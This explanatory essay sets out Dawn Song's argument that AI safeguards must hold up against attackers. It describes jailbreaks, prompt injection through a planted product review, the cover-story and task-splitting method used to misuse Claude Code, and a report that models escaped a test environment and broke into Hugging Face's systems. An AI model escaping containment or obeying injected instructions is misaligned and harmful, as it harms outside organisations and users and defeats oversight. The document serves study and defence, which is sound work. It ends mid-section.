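# Dawn Song's argument that AI safety must hold up against attackers

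## What Song means by AI safety and AI security

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should design and judge AI systems assuming that people will attack them. Since 2023 she has applied this argument to AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, and to alignment, which aims to make a system pursue the goals and follow the values its developers intend. She considers a safeguard inadequate if it works only when nobody is trying to break it.

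Song came to machine learning from computer security. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2002, taught at Carnegie Mellon University until 2007 and then returned to Berkeley, where she is a professor and co-directs the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her in 2025, and its profile, *Dawn X. Song*, lists research on software, network and database security, applied cryptography, and the overlap of machine learning and security. She won a MacArthur Fellowship in 2010, and MATS's *Dawn Song* ranks her as the most cited scholar in computer security. She took part in the International AI Safety Report and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose principles include "Adversarial Resilience".

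### Her two definitions

In a lecture on 8 December 2025, Song defined AI safety as "preventing harm that a system might inflict upon the external environment" and AI security as "protecting the system itself against harm and exploitation from malicious external actors". The wording comes from *Lecture 12* (2025), a set of published notes on the talk. By these definitions, a chatbot fails at safety if it gives a patient dangerous advice, and at security if it leaks its confidential instructions to a stranger who probes for them.

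*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, May 2024), which Song co-wrote with 24 others, used almost the same two sentences before the lecture. The paper described what safety and security "typically" focus on, a qualifier the lecture notes omit. It was describing how people in fields such as aviation and nuclear power had historically divided the work.

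Song connects AI safety and AI security through attackers. Song (2023), in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, told an audience of researchers that "it's really important to consider AI safety in the adversarial setting", where someone is deliberately trying to make the system fail. She expects attackers because, she says, they have followed every earlier technology. Lau (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, a Hong Kong course lecture that draws on Song's slides from autumn 2024, makes the same connection alongside the definitions of both terms. The lecture gives the example that alignment mechanisms have to withstand attacks.

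Attackers vary greatly in what they can do, so security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. Song and White's list of attackers in *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI* includes a person who can only type prompts, an insider who knows how the system works, and someone who never interacts with the system directly but plants text on web pages it will read.

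An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Lau shows a stop sign with a few blank labels stuck on it, which an image classifier classifies as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Attacks on language models usually target safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them. In Song and White's example, a shopper asks an AI agent (a system that can take actions as well as write text) to summarise product reviews, one of which contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, visits a phishing site and hands over data.

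### Is security part of safety?

Song links AI safety and AI security but leaves their exact relation open. By the definitions alone, they are separate aims because they protect different things. But if safety has to consider the adversarial setting, defending the system seems to be part of safety work. In *Agent Security Explained By Dawn Song*, a summary of one of Song's course lectures, Pignati calls the two inseparable in practice.

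Qi and colleagues instead describe a causal relation, in which an adversary breaks some property of the system, the system then misbehaves, and people outside it get hurt. Because a security failure can lead to a safety failure in this way, they call security "oftentimes" a "pre-condition" for safety. They add that a breach need not lead to outside harm.

This causal reading seems to fit what Song says best. It keeps her two definitions distinct and still explains why someone who cares about safety should care about attacks. Her argument also requires nothing more, because if an attacker can switch off a safeguard, anyone who relies on it to protect the public needs to know how hard that would be.

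Whether safety includes security affects both funding and regulation. Qi and colleagues point out that the US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. Much of what Song counts as safety research would therefore have been ineligible for its funding. Medical device manufacturers already had a risk management framework for safety, but in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Translation makes the two ideas harder to distinguish, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*).

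### Average case and worst case

Attackers also change how one should measure a safeguard. Let L(x) be the loss, the damage the system does when it receives input x. Let D be the distribution of inputs that the system ordinarily meets, and let A be the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker to choose from. There are then two quantities to look at:

> average-case loss = E[L(x)], with x drawn at random from D
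>
> worst-case loss = max L(x), over every x in A

Average-case reliability is how rarely the system fails on ordinary inputs, so it is high when the first quantity is low. Worst-case robustness is whether the system still behaves acceptably on the most damaging input an attacker can supply, and that depends on the second. (In her 2023 talk Song spoke of "benign" and "adversarial" environments; the language of average and worst cases comes from the joint paper.)

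Qi and colleagues describe safety training as a way to minimise expected loss over a fixed collection of examples. Developers collect a large set of prompts that ask for prohibited things and adjust the model until it is unlikely to answer them. Security is a minimax problem, in which the defender looks for the system with the smallest maximum loss, knowing that the adversary will try to cause that maximum. If ordinary users trigger a failure by accident once in a million times, an attacker may still be able to trigger it every time.

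Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 random attempt in 10,000. It is 99.99% reliable. Now suppose an attacker makes 50,000 independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9999^50,000, or about 0.7%, so the attacker gets through at least once with probability

> 1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

and should expect about five successes. Even odds arrive after roughly 6,900 attempts. And this attacker is a fool, who draws prompts at random and learns nothing from the results. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and anything else as 0, the average-case loss here is 0.0001, while the worst-case loss is 1 as soon as A contains a single input that works.

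The 99.3% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning each has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding whatever happened on the earlier ones. If an attacker picks one prompt at random and sends it 50,000 times to a model that always answers it the same way, the chance of success stays at 1 in 10,000. Real prompts resemble one another to some degree, so a blind attacker's chance should be below 99.3%.

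An attacker can raise the odds through adaptive search, studying each refusal and rewriting the prompt accordingly. Once the chance per attempt reaches 1 in 100, about 500 attempts give the same 99.3% chance of success. Account bans cut the number of attempts. If the provider closes an account after 100 tries, the blind attacker has about a 1% chance per account and needs 500 accounts to get back to 99.3%. The bans make an attack more work but leave the model just as vulnerable to each attempt. The number of attempts is therefore an important part of a threat model.

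A successful attack shows that the worst-case loss is high, but ordinary testing can't establish that it is low, because the next attack may succeed however many have failed. One response among researchers in Song's field is the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail as well as whether it works. Qi and colleagues think AI developers have too little of it. In the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model, they counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of the five about attacks on AI. Another response is to make systems secure by design, building them so that whole classes of attack are impossible instead of finding and fixing flaws later. Song and White call this "the ultimate goal" and have mathematical proofs about software in mind.

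Average-case reliability still has value. Qi and colleagues object when critics cite jailbreaks to dismiss safety training altogether, since it does reduce accidental harm. They also warn that average-case and worst-case reliability can conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, improves its worst-case performance but often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, which can itself make the model less safe to use.

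### Three hard cases

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, but hasn't yet used them. Under Song's definitions, this is a security failure. It hasn't yet harmed the outside world, but Song defines safety in terms of preventing harm, and prevention is already weaker because the thief can run the model beyond the reach of the developer's monitoring and account bans. The theft is therefore best described as a security failure that has raised the safety risk, but not as a safety failure unless someone gets hurt.

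A paying customer who jailbreaks a model is harder to classify, because the customer has every right to use the service and has not broken into anything. If the model then helps with a real crime, both safety and security have failed, since a malicious outsider exploited the system. The case is less clear when the customer is merely curious and the forbidden answer is useless. Critics of jailbreak research emphasize such cases, arguing that the bomb recipes jailbroken models produce are too naive to endanger anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. This position is reasonable and prepares developers for models whose forbidden answers are dangerous, but it stretches the word "malicious" in the definition. They concede that users who attack a system out of curiosity or for amusement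 fall into a grey area.

If a hiring model marks down qualified applicants from one ethnic group and no attacker is involved, that is a safety failure but not a security failure. This limits how far one can take Song's position, because a system could resist every attack in its threat model and still discriminate in this way.

### Other ways of drawing the line

Lin, Sun and Shroff also distinguish the terms in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (June 2025), but they do so by intent. Safety is about unintended harm, from sources such as bugs, bias and misaligned objectives, and security is about deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line garbles the message, Bob can detect the error using a checksum, a short number that Alice computes from the text. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs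 a code that depends on a secret key.

This scheme classifies the three cases in much the same way, with theft and jailbreaks under security and bias under safety. Lin and colleagues differ from Song over her central phrase, "AI safety in the adversarial setting". They frame safety as a question about how a system behaves in "non-adversarial environments", which makes the phrase close to a contradiction, since they treat problems involving an attacker as security. Song counts harm to outsiders as a safety matter, whoever triggers it. Lin and colleagues come close to her usage when they call the crash of a hijacked car a safety failure, and they too regard security as a prerequisite for safety.

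Intent is also hard to use as a test when someone openly asks a model for malicious code and gets it, because the person meant harm but broke no safeguard. Lin and colleagues list harmful instructions in their safety column and intentional misuse for malicious code in their security column, so the case fits both, whereas Song treats it as a safety failure.

The meaning of "AI security" has broadened. In *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide agenda from July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that a decade ago the phrase mostly meant adversarial machine learning (inputs that fool classifiers, and poisoned training data). They now use it for everything where cybersecurity and AI meet, including the protection of model weights, whether models make cyberattacks easier, the use of AI for defence, and the containment of AI agents that may themselves be malicious. Some people also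 use it for AI's place in national security strategy, a meaning that Gekker and colleagues mostly set aside. The experts they consulted ranked a standard taxonomy among the field's ten most cost-effective priorities.

Song's definition of security is narrower than this in two ways. Gekker and colleagues treat whether a model helps criminals break into a bank's computers as an AI security question, but by her definitions it is a safety question, since the harm falls on the bank. She also limits attackers to "external actors", which excludes an AI system that attacks its own surroundings. That exclusion matters more now than when she and her co-authors wrote the definitions. In October 2026, the 420 signatories of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) responded to incidents in which AI models got past weak containment and compromised other organisations'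 systems. They wrote that one can read these incidents as evidence for the importance of alignment or as a lapse in standard cybersecurity practice. By Song's definitions, the developers had a safety failure but not a security failure, because no outsider had attacked them.

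## The argument, premise by premise

Song put the argument to an audience of AI safety researchers in a short talk in December 2023. It runs in four steps:

1. Attackers take up new technology. Song said that they "always follow the footsteps of new technology development or sometimes even lead it".
2. As AI controls more systems, attackers gain more by attacking it.
3. The more AI can do, the more damage attackers can cause by misusing it.
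4. AI therefore needs safety mechanisms that are "resilient against adversarial attacks", and alignment has to meet the same standard.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions, and step 4 is a demand on developers that doesn't quite follow from them. Even if attackers are numerous, motivated and dangerous, a weak safety mechanism might do no harm if something else stops them. Song must also assume, though she didn't say so in the talk, that the safety mechanism is what keeps attackers from doing damage. Her predictions have held up fairly well, so most of the serious disagreement is about this assumption.

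### What has changed since 2017

Song made all three predictions before ChatGPT existed. They appear, in nearly the words she used in 2023, on a page headed "AI in the presence of attacker" in her August 2017 slides for *AI and Security in Cyber Physical Systems*. She reused the page that November in her slides for *AI and Security*.

In 2017 she made a more modest demand, that developers evaluate learning systems "under adversarial events, not just normal events". She compared this to testing ordinary software, where regression testing checks that normal users don't run into errors and security testing looks for errors an attacker could exploit. She was thinking mostly of image classifiers and game-playing programs.

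By 2023 she was applying the same predictions to safety-trained language models and demanding that alignment, too, hold up against attackers. In October 2024, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to a Safe, Responsible AI Future*, a talk about AI policy, she reduced the argument to a remark that considering attackers was important "for many reasons that I won't go through". She gave the predictions in full again in December 2025, according to *Lecture 12*, this time about AI agents. The stakes are higher with agents because, as Song and White wrote in 2026, they "don't just say harmful things" but also delete files, send emails and change databases.

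Song's argument has covered attackers' use of AI from the start. The 2017 slides divide the problem into "attack AI" and "misuse AI", and misuse includes finding flaws in other people's systems. Song later added measurement, and from 2025 she gave whole talks on attackers' use of AI.

Song gave a remedy for each side of that old division, writing "Need security in learning systems" for attacks on AI and "Need security in other systems" for misuse of AI. The second remedy is close to what critics of model-level safeguards would say years later. Safety-trained models blurred the division, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot attacks the AI in order to misuse it. This is probably why she could ask the same question about alignment in 2023 that she had asked about image classifiers in 2017.

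### Do attackers follow new technology?

Attackers clearly do follow new technology in conventional computing. Song's 2017 slides describe Mirai, a network of more than 400,000 hijacked devices, including security cameras and baby monitors, that knocked websites offline. "Always" is too strong, since nobody attacks a technology that nobody uses, but the argument requires only that attackers appear once a technology becomes important.

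Critics within machine learning accepted that attackers exist but argued that they don't do what researchers study. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Most papers on adversarial examples let the attacker make only imperceptible changes to an image, but few gave an example of a real attacker limited in this way. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign or knock it over.

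Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues made this argument in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). Much of the research literature relies on gradients, which tell an attacker which small changes to an input will mislead the model most. The team examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and found simple tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos.

Some of Song's early evidence is open to this criticism. Her group made Clarifai, a commercial image moderation service, change its label for a picture from "drug" (0.99 confidence) to "safe" (0.96) by estimating gradients from the service's outputs. Although the product was real, the attackers were researchers. Her other 2017 example, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, is less open to the criticism because ordinary users taught Tay to post abuse in 2016 without having to compute anything.

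Language models have made the criticism less damaging to Song, because easy attacks and the attacks researchers study are now often the same and require only typing. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. They got past its safety training by telling it that it worked for a legitimate security firm and by splitting the operation into tasks that looked innocent on their own. In July 2025 someone inserted an instruction into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon reported no damage to customers.

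Many attackers still don't target the model's behaviour at all. Song and White cite a 2026 report from the security firm HiddenLayer that ranks malware in model repositories, the public libraries where developers download models, as the top source of AI breaches, at 35%. So Gilmer and Apruzzese were right about attackers' methods, but Song's prediction still stands. Their criticism implies that developers should make safeguards resist plausible cover stories before gradient attacks.

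### Does control make AI a better target?

Song's second prediction is the least controversial, but an AI system that controls something valuable is a good target only if attacking it is easier than other routes to the same goal, such as stealing a password. According to Song's own 2017 slides, more than 80% of break-ins start with social engineering, which means tricking people.

Agents have changed that comparison. A prompt injection against a chatbot with no tools produces bad text, but the same injection against an agent with access to someone's inbox can give the attacker their emails. One planted web page can also reach many agents at once. Song and White cite a count of tens of thousands of exposed agents built on OpenClaw, a popular framework. This count shows how many agents are open to attack, but gives little indication of how many have been compromised.

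### Does capability make misuse worse?

In her October 2024 talk, Song recommended assessing AI by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what attackers could do without it. She, Guo, Potter and other colleagues applied this test to each stage of a cyberattack in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). They found that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, through phishing and deepfakes, but that most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research. In her February 2025 talk, *Impact of Frontier AI in the Landscape of Cyber Security*, Song likewise said that AI's ability to attack machines was still limited.

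Her group then built a benchmark, *CyberGym*, to track that ability (Wang, Shi et al., 2026). It contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. An AI agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before it was fixed, and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the old version of the program but not the fixed one, so an agent can't score by triggering some other bug.

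Scores have risen quickly. The lower figures in this table come from a 2026 slide by Song and White. The higher ones come from the public leaderboard as of August 2026, which the security company TrendAI reproduced in *Ranked First on CyberGym*.

| System | Flaws reproduced | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5% | Song and White |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12% | Song and White |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | Song and White |
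| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | Song and White |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | Song and White |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | TrendAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% | TrendAI |
| AESIR, TrendAI's multi-model system | 97.0% | TrendAI |

Part of the rise from 5% to 65% comes from comparing different companies' models. Anthropic's models alone went from 12% to 65%, still more than a fivefold increase.

The number of attempts matters too. In *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, her November 2025 talk, Song reported that Sonnet 4.5 reproduced about 28% of the flaws with one attempt each and about 67% with thirty. The model still failed on about a third of the flaws, whereas it would have reproduced practically all of them if every attempt at every flaw had an independent 28% chance of success. More attempts therefore help a great deal, but some flaws are beyond a given model.

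AESIR's main model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 65% on Song and White's slide, so much of the gain to TrendAI's 97% came from the engineering around the model. TrendAI put the system through 60 rounds of development and carried successful attacks over from one task to related ones. It also solved about 30% of the tasks without AI, mostly by fuzzing, a decades-old technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes. By the marginal-risk test, those tasks are weak evidence of what AI adds. Still, the AI fees for the whole effort came to about $6,000, or roughly $4 per flaw.

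Reproducing a flaw from a description also falls short of an attack. Song's group tested the harder task of finding unknown flaws, and its agents found 35, often for a few dollars each, in software that developers had been fuzzing for years. A successor benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether agents can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the centre Song co-directs, reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 127 times with two hours per task and 204 times with six, while Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at around 15.

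In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models on the ExploitGym benchmark without their usual safeguards. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw to escape the test environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker directed them, so the episode is evidence about capability, not about misuse.

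Since then, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #80* has described reports that Iranian and Chinese hackers are using AI to launch far more attacks, including on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, attribute an unusual run of serious flaws and break-ins in October 2026 partly to AI. These reports are more about the number of attacks than the damage each one does, but Song's prediction now looks right for software as well as for people.

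### One flaw against all of them

Song has a further reason to expect capable AI to favour attackers. They "only need to find one attack that works", she said in her November 2025 talk, while defenders have to fix every bug. A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has *n* flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. Defenders fix each flaw in time with probability *p*, and attackers find and exploit each remaining flaw with probability *q*. If the flaws are independent,

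> chance that no attack succeeds = [1 − q(1 − p)]^n

If the system has 40 flaws, defenders fix 90% of them, and attackers find 5% of the rest, it has about an 82% chance of surviving. If better AI raises the attackers' rate to 50%, that chance drops to 13%. Defenders would then have to fix 99% of the flaws to bring it back to 82%.

Defenders can use the same models, and they may be able to use them better. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave agents 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them and exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Agents that the researchers built themselves showed no such clear advantage in defence. Song co-authored that study, and in *How we enhance cybersecurity defences before the attackers in an AGI world*, Walden, Chua and Song (2025) write that AI is often better at defensive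 tasks such as patching. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *A thousand fewer paths to root* that one automated run had confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in Linux that let a user with limited rights take over a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw.

The first of two problems with this reply is the quality of the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models patch six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and broke nothing else, and few patches met that standard. The models often added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Six difficult cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they are a reason to distrust high patching scores.

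The other problem is delay, since a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Song cites an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to deploy a fix. An attacker with a capable model can use that time, and AI that writes patches faster doesn't shorten it.

Song concluded in November 2025 that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Guo and colleagues agree but think the balance could eventually shift towards defenders. That seems fair, though "one flaw is enough" is too simple as a general rule. Attacks have stages, as Song notes elsewhere in the same talk, and a defender can stop an attack by interrupting any one of them. Layered defences therefore reverse the asymmetry, since an attacker who has a 90% chance of success at each of seven stages gets through all seven less than half the time.

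All of this concerns ordinary software. A company that runs its own chatbot can update it overnight, so it avoids the hospitals' delay. But it has no finite list of flaws to fix, because an attacker can type anything.

### Must the model resist attack, or the whole system?

Even if Song's predictions are all correct, it doesn't follow that the model itself has to withstand attack. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued against that conclusion in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that whether text is dangerous usually depends on facts the model can't see. A phishing email may read exactly like a legitimate message from a bank and be malicious only because of the link or attachment the criminal adds afterwards. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse honest users too.

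They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where the context is visible. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

The Claude Code campaign fits their argument well. Each task looked harmless by itself, so a model judging one request at a time had little reason to refuse. Anthropic stopped the hackers by noticing the pattern across their activity and banning their accounts. Making the model harder to jailbreak would have slowed them down, but even a model that follows its refusal policy perfectly is hard to protect this way when it should accept each individual request.

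Their argument is weaker when the user is the victim. When a poisoned web page hijacks an agent, the harm can happen within seconds using permissions the user granted, and there may be no later scanner to catch it. Even then, the model need not be the only defence, because the developer can restrict what the agent may do without asking. But if the developer gives an agent free use of a private inbox and the open web, the model's judgement may be the only remaining defence, and then it has to hold up under attack.

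So it follows from Song's predictions that the whole system must resist attack, including the model wherever the rest of the system depends on it, but not that every model must resist attack by itself. This reading also fits her past statements better. In 2017 she looked to "other systems" to remedy misuse, and in 2024 she called for greater resilience in society at large. The abstract of her 2026 talk with White, *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI*, offers "a system-level view". Her 2023 talk put more weight on the model than the others did, but even there she called for resilient "safety mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to include a spam filter.

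Attackers can still reach defences that are moved outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues saw criminals use blurred logos to evade phishing filters, which are the kind of outside defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

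## How safeguards fare against attackers

In her December 2023 talk, Song claimed that safety-trained language models were "pretty brittle under adversarial attacks" and that "we really don't have effective general adversarial defenses today". She said researchers had found many kinds of attack, while progress on defence had been "extremely slow". Later tests largely support both claims, but defence has since improved a great deal in some areas.

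### GPT-4 under attack in 2023

Song's main evidence was *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study she had co-written. It compared the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness, and robustness to adversarial text, unfamiliar input and misleading worked examples. The models were tested both under benign conditions and with prompts designed to mislead them.

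In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,200 harmless and 1,200 toxic openings, 25 times each. The table gives the share of openings for which an automated detector rated at least one of the 25 continuations toxic.

| Model | Instructions | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci), without safety training | none | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | benign | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | benign | 0.3% | 31% |
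| GPT-3.5 | adversarial | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | adversarial | 100% | 100% |

Safety training had worked well under benign conditions, but the adversarial instructions removed all of its benefit. The instructions made both models far more toxic than GPT-3 on harmless openings.

Song also noted a second result, that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 under benign conditions but could do worse under attack. This difference is much smaller. Both models are so close to 100% under attack that their figures in the table barely differ. The gap is clearer in the average toxicity score (from 0 to 1) of the worst of the 25 continuations. For harmless openings, GPT-4 scored 0.11 against GPT-3.5's 0.13 under benign instructions, and 0.91 against 0.76 under adversarial ones.

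She suggested this was because GPT-4 is better at following instructions, including an attacker's. The other tests fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-4 was easier than GPT-3.5 to prompt into endorsing stereotypes, but it was more robust when attackers altered the wording of a text it had to classify, and it was generally better at protecting personal information. Wang and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility.

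The 100% figure also depends on a fairly powerful attacker. Some of the adversarial instructions were in the system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it. Customers can't normally change the system prompt.

### A public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of models by inviting the public to attack them. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

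That is about one success in every 29 attempts, far higher than the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier arithmetic example. Attackers repeatedly got past every model's safeguards and achieved every type of violation the organisers had targeted. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. A single attempt produced violations in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model. For most models, ten attempts produced violations in nearly all settings. These attacks had already succeeded at least once, so the figures measure how well they carry over to other models, and a beginner starting from nothing would do worse.

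The competition also gives a reason not to generalise from GPT-4. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that co-sponsored the event, found almost no relationship between the models' robustness and their scores on a hard science test, which accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models were not reliably easier or harder to attack, so developers can't count on capability to make models safer.

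### How much work a jailbreak takes now

If every model eventually fails, how much work an attack takes is more informative than whether it succeeds. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts tested each for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of malicious requests, in biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to find one for the older system, and more than seven hours and a new technique for the newer one. The Institute had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

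Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and companies have worked hardest on preventing biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, Davies (2025) said that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Times also varied by provider. According to the talk's transcript, the team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others.

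The Singapore research agenda that Song helped to steer in 2026 also concluded that human experts and automated attacks could still consistently get past the safeguards on leading models, but that developers had greatly increased the effort this required. It described adversarial training as a standard but flawed defence.

The strongest evidence of progress is from July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. It was $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude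 Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

This test was deliberately easy. In the podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* from The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave explained that the team had left out adaptive attacks, and said a determined expert could still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks. Fable 5 had already failed once. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

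Other developers' models remain about as fragile as GPT-4 was in 2023. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on the new one without changes. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026) that Kimi complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, and with up to 99.4% under a simple attack. The gap between benign and adversarial conditions is almost exactly the same as in the GPT-4 table, though the tests measured different things.

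A jailbreak matters less if it also makes the model less capable. Gleave cited one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but also newer work from Anthropic in which recent models lost almost no accuracy. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making models less capable.

### What has held and what needs revising

Song's word "general" still fits, because nobody has a defence that works across all models, kinds of harm and attackers. The clearest gap is in models whose weights anyone can download. In 2023 Song warned that a handful of malicious training examples could completely break a model's safety training, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques still remove it cheaply from such models. Users of these models can also switch off any outside monitoring. According to Gleave, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break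 a leading model of this kind.

"Brittle" no longer describes every safety-trained model, and "extremely slow" is also out of date, at least for the companies that have invested most. Gleave has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and for most of that time thought the problem was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation. An attacker can fool an image classifier with invisible noise, but to give this kind of help, a model has to understand what the attacker wants and keep cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

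Much of the improvement came from monitors and filters around the model and from better safety training. Song's 2023 claim was about safety-trained models, so it may still be partly true of the models inside the best-defended systems.

The new defences also affect harmless requests. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. He argued that developers can accept such wide margins in biology but not in programming, which is where the customers are and where malicious code looks much like ordinary code. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December that therefore scores models on answering harmless requests as well as on refusing harmful ones, including under common attacks.

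Could developers close the remaining gaps simply by continuing to find and fix jailbreaks? Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when this would succeed. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a probability *ε* of finding any given attack that still works. Suppose also that developers fix everything they find and that later updates never undo a fix. Then

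> chance that some attack still works after *t* rounds ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

With a million attacks and *ε* = 1%, about 1,830 rounds bring this chance below 1%. But an *ε* of 1% is a demanding assumption. If all million attacks work at the start, testers must find 10,000 of them on average in the first round. In practice, each fix would have to stop a whole family of related attacks.

The number of attacks also grows as models accept longer inputs and use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that, as a result, developers may eventually fix every attack but always have others left to fix. This would explain how jailbreaks can become much harder to find without disappearing. The DeepSeek result shows a more basic failure, since the developer hadn't fixed an attack that was already public.

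### Why agents are harder to defend

In the earlier example, an instruction hidden in a product review sends a shopper's agent to a phishing site. The shopper asked for nothing harmful, and the attacker never spoke to the agent or needed an account, so refusing bad requests and banning bad customers don't help.

Song and White trace the problem to language models receiving their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which is which. They compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, but there is no equivalent yet for language models.

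The agent also has legitimate access to the web and to the shopper's data. A firewall won't stop the attack, because the attacker has changed the agent's goal without breaking into anything. Since an agent takes many steps by itself, one bad instruction can affect every later step before anyone notices.

In the competition, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than forbidden text, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

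### Layers and least privilege

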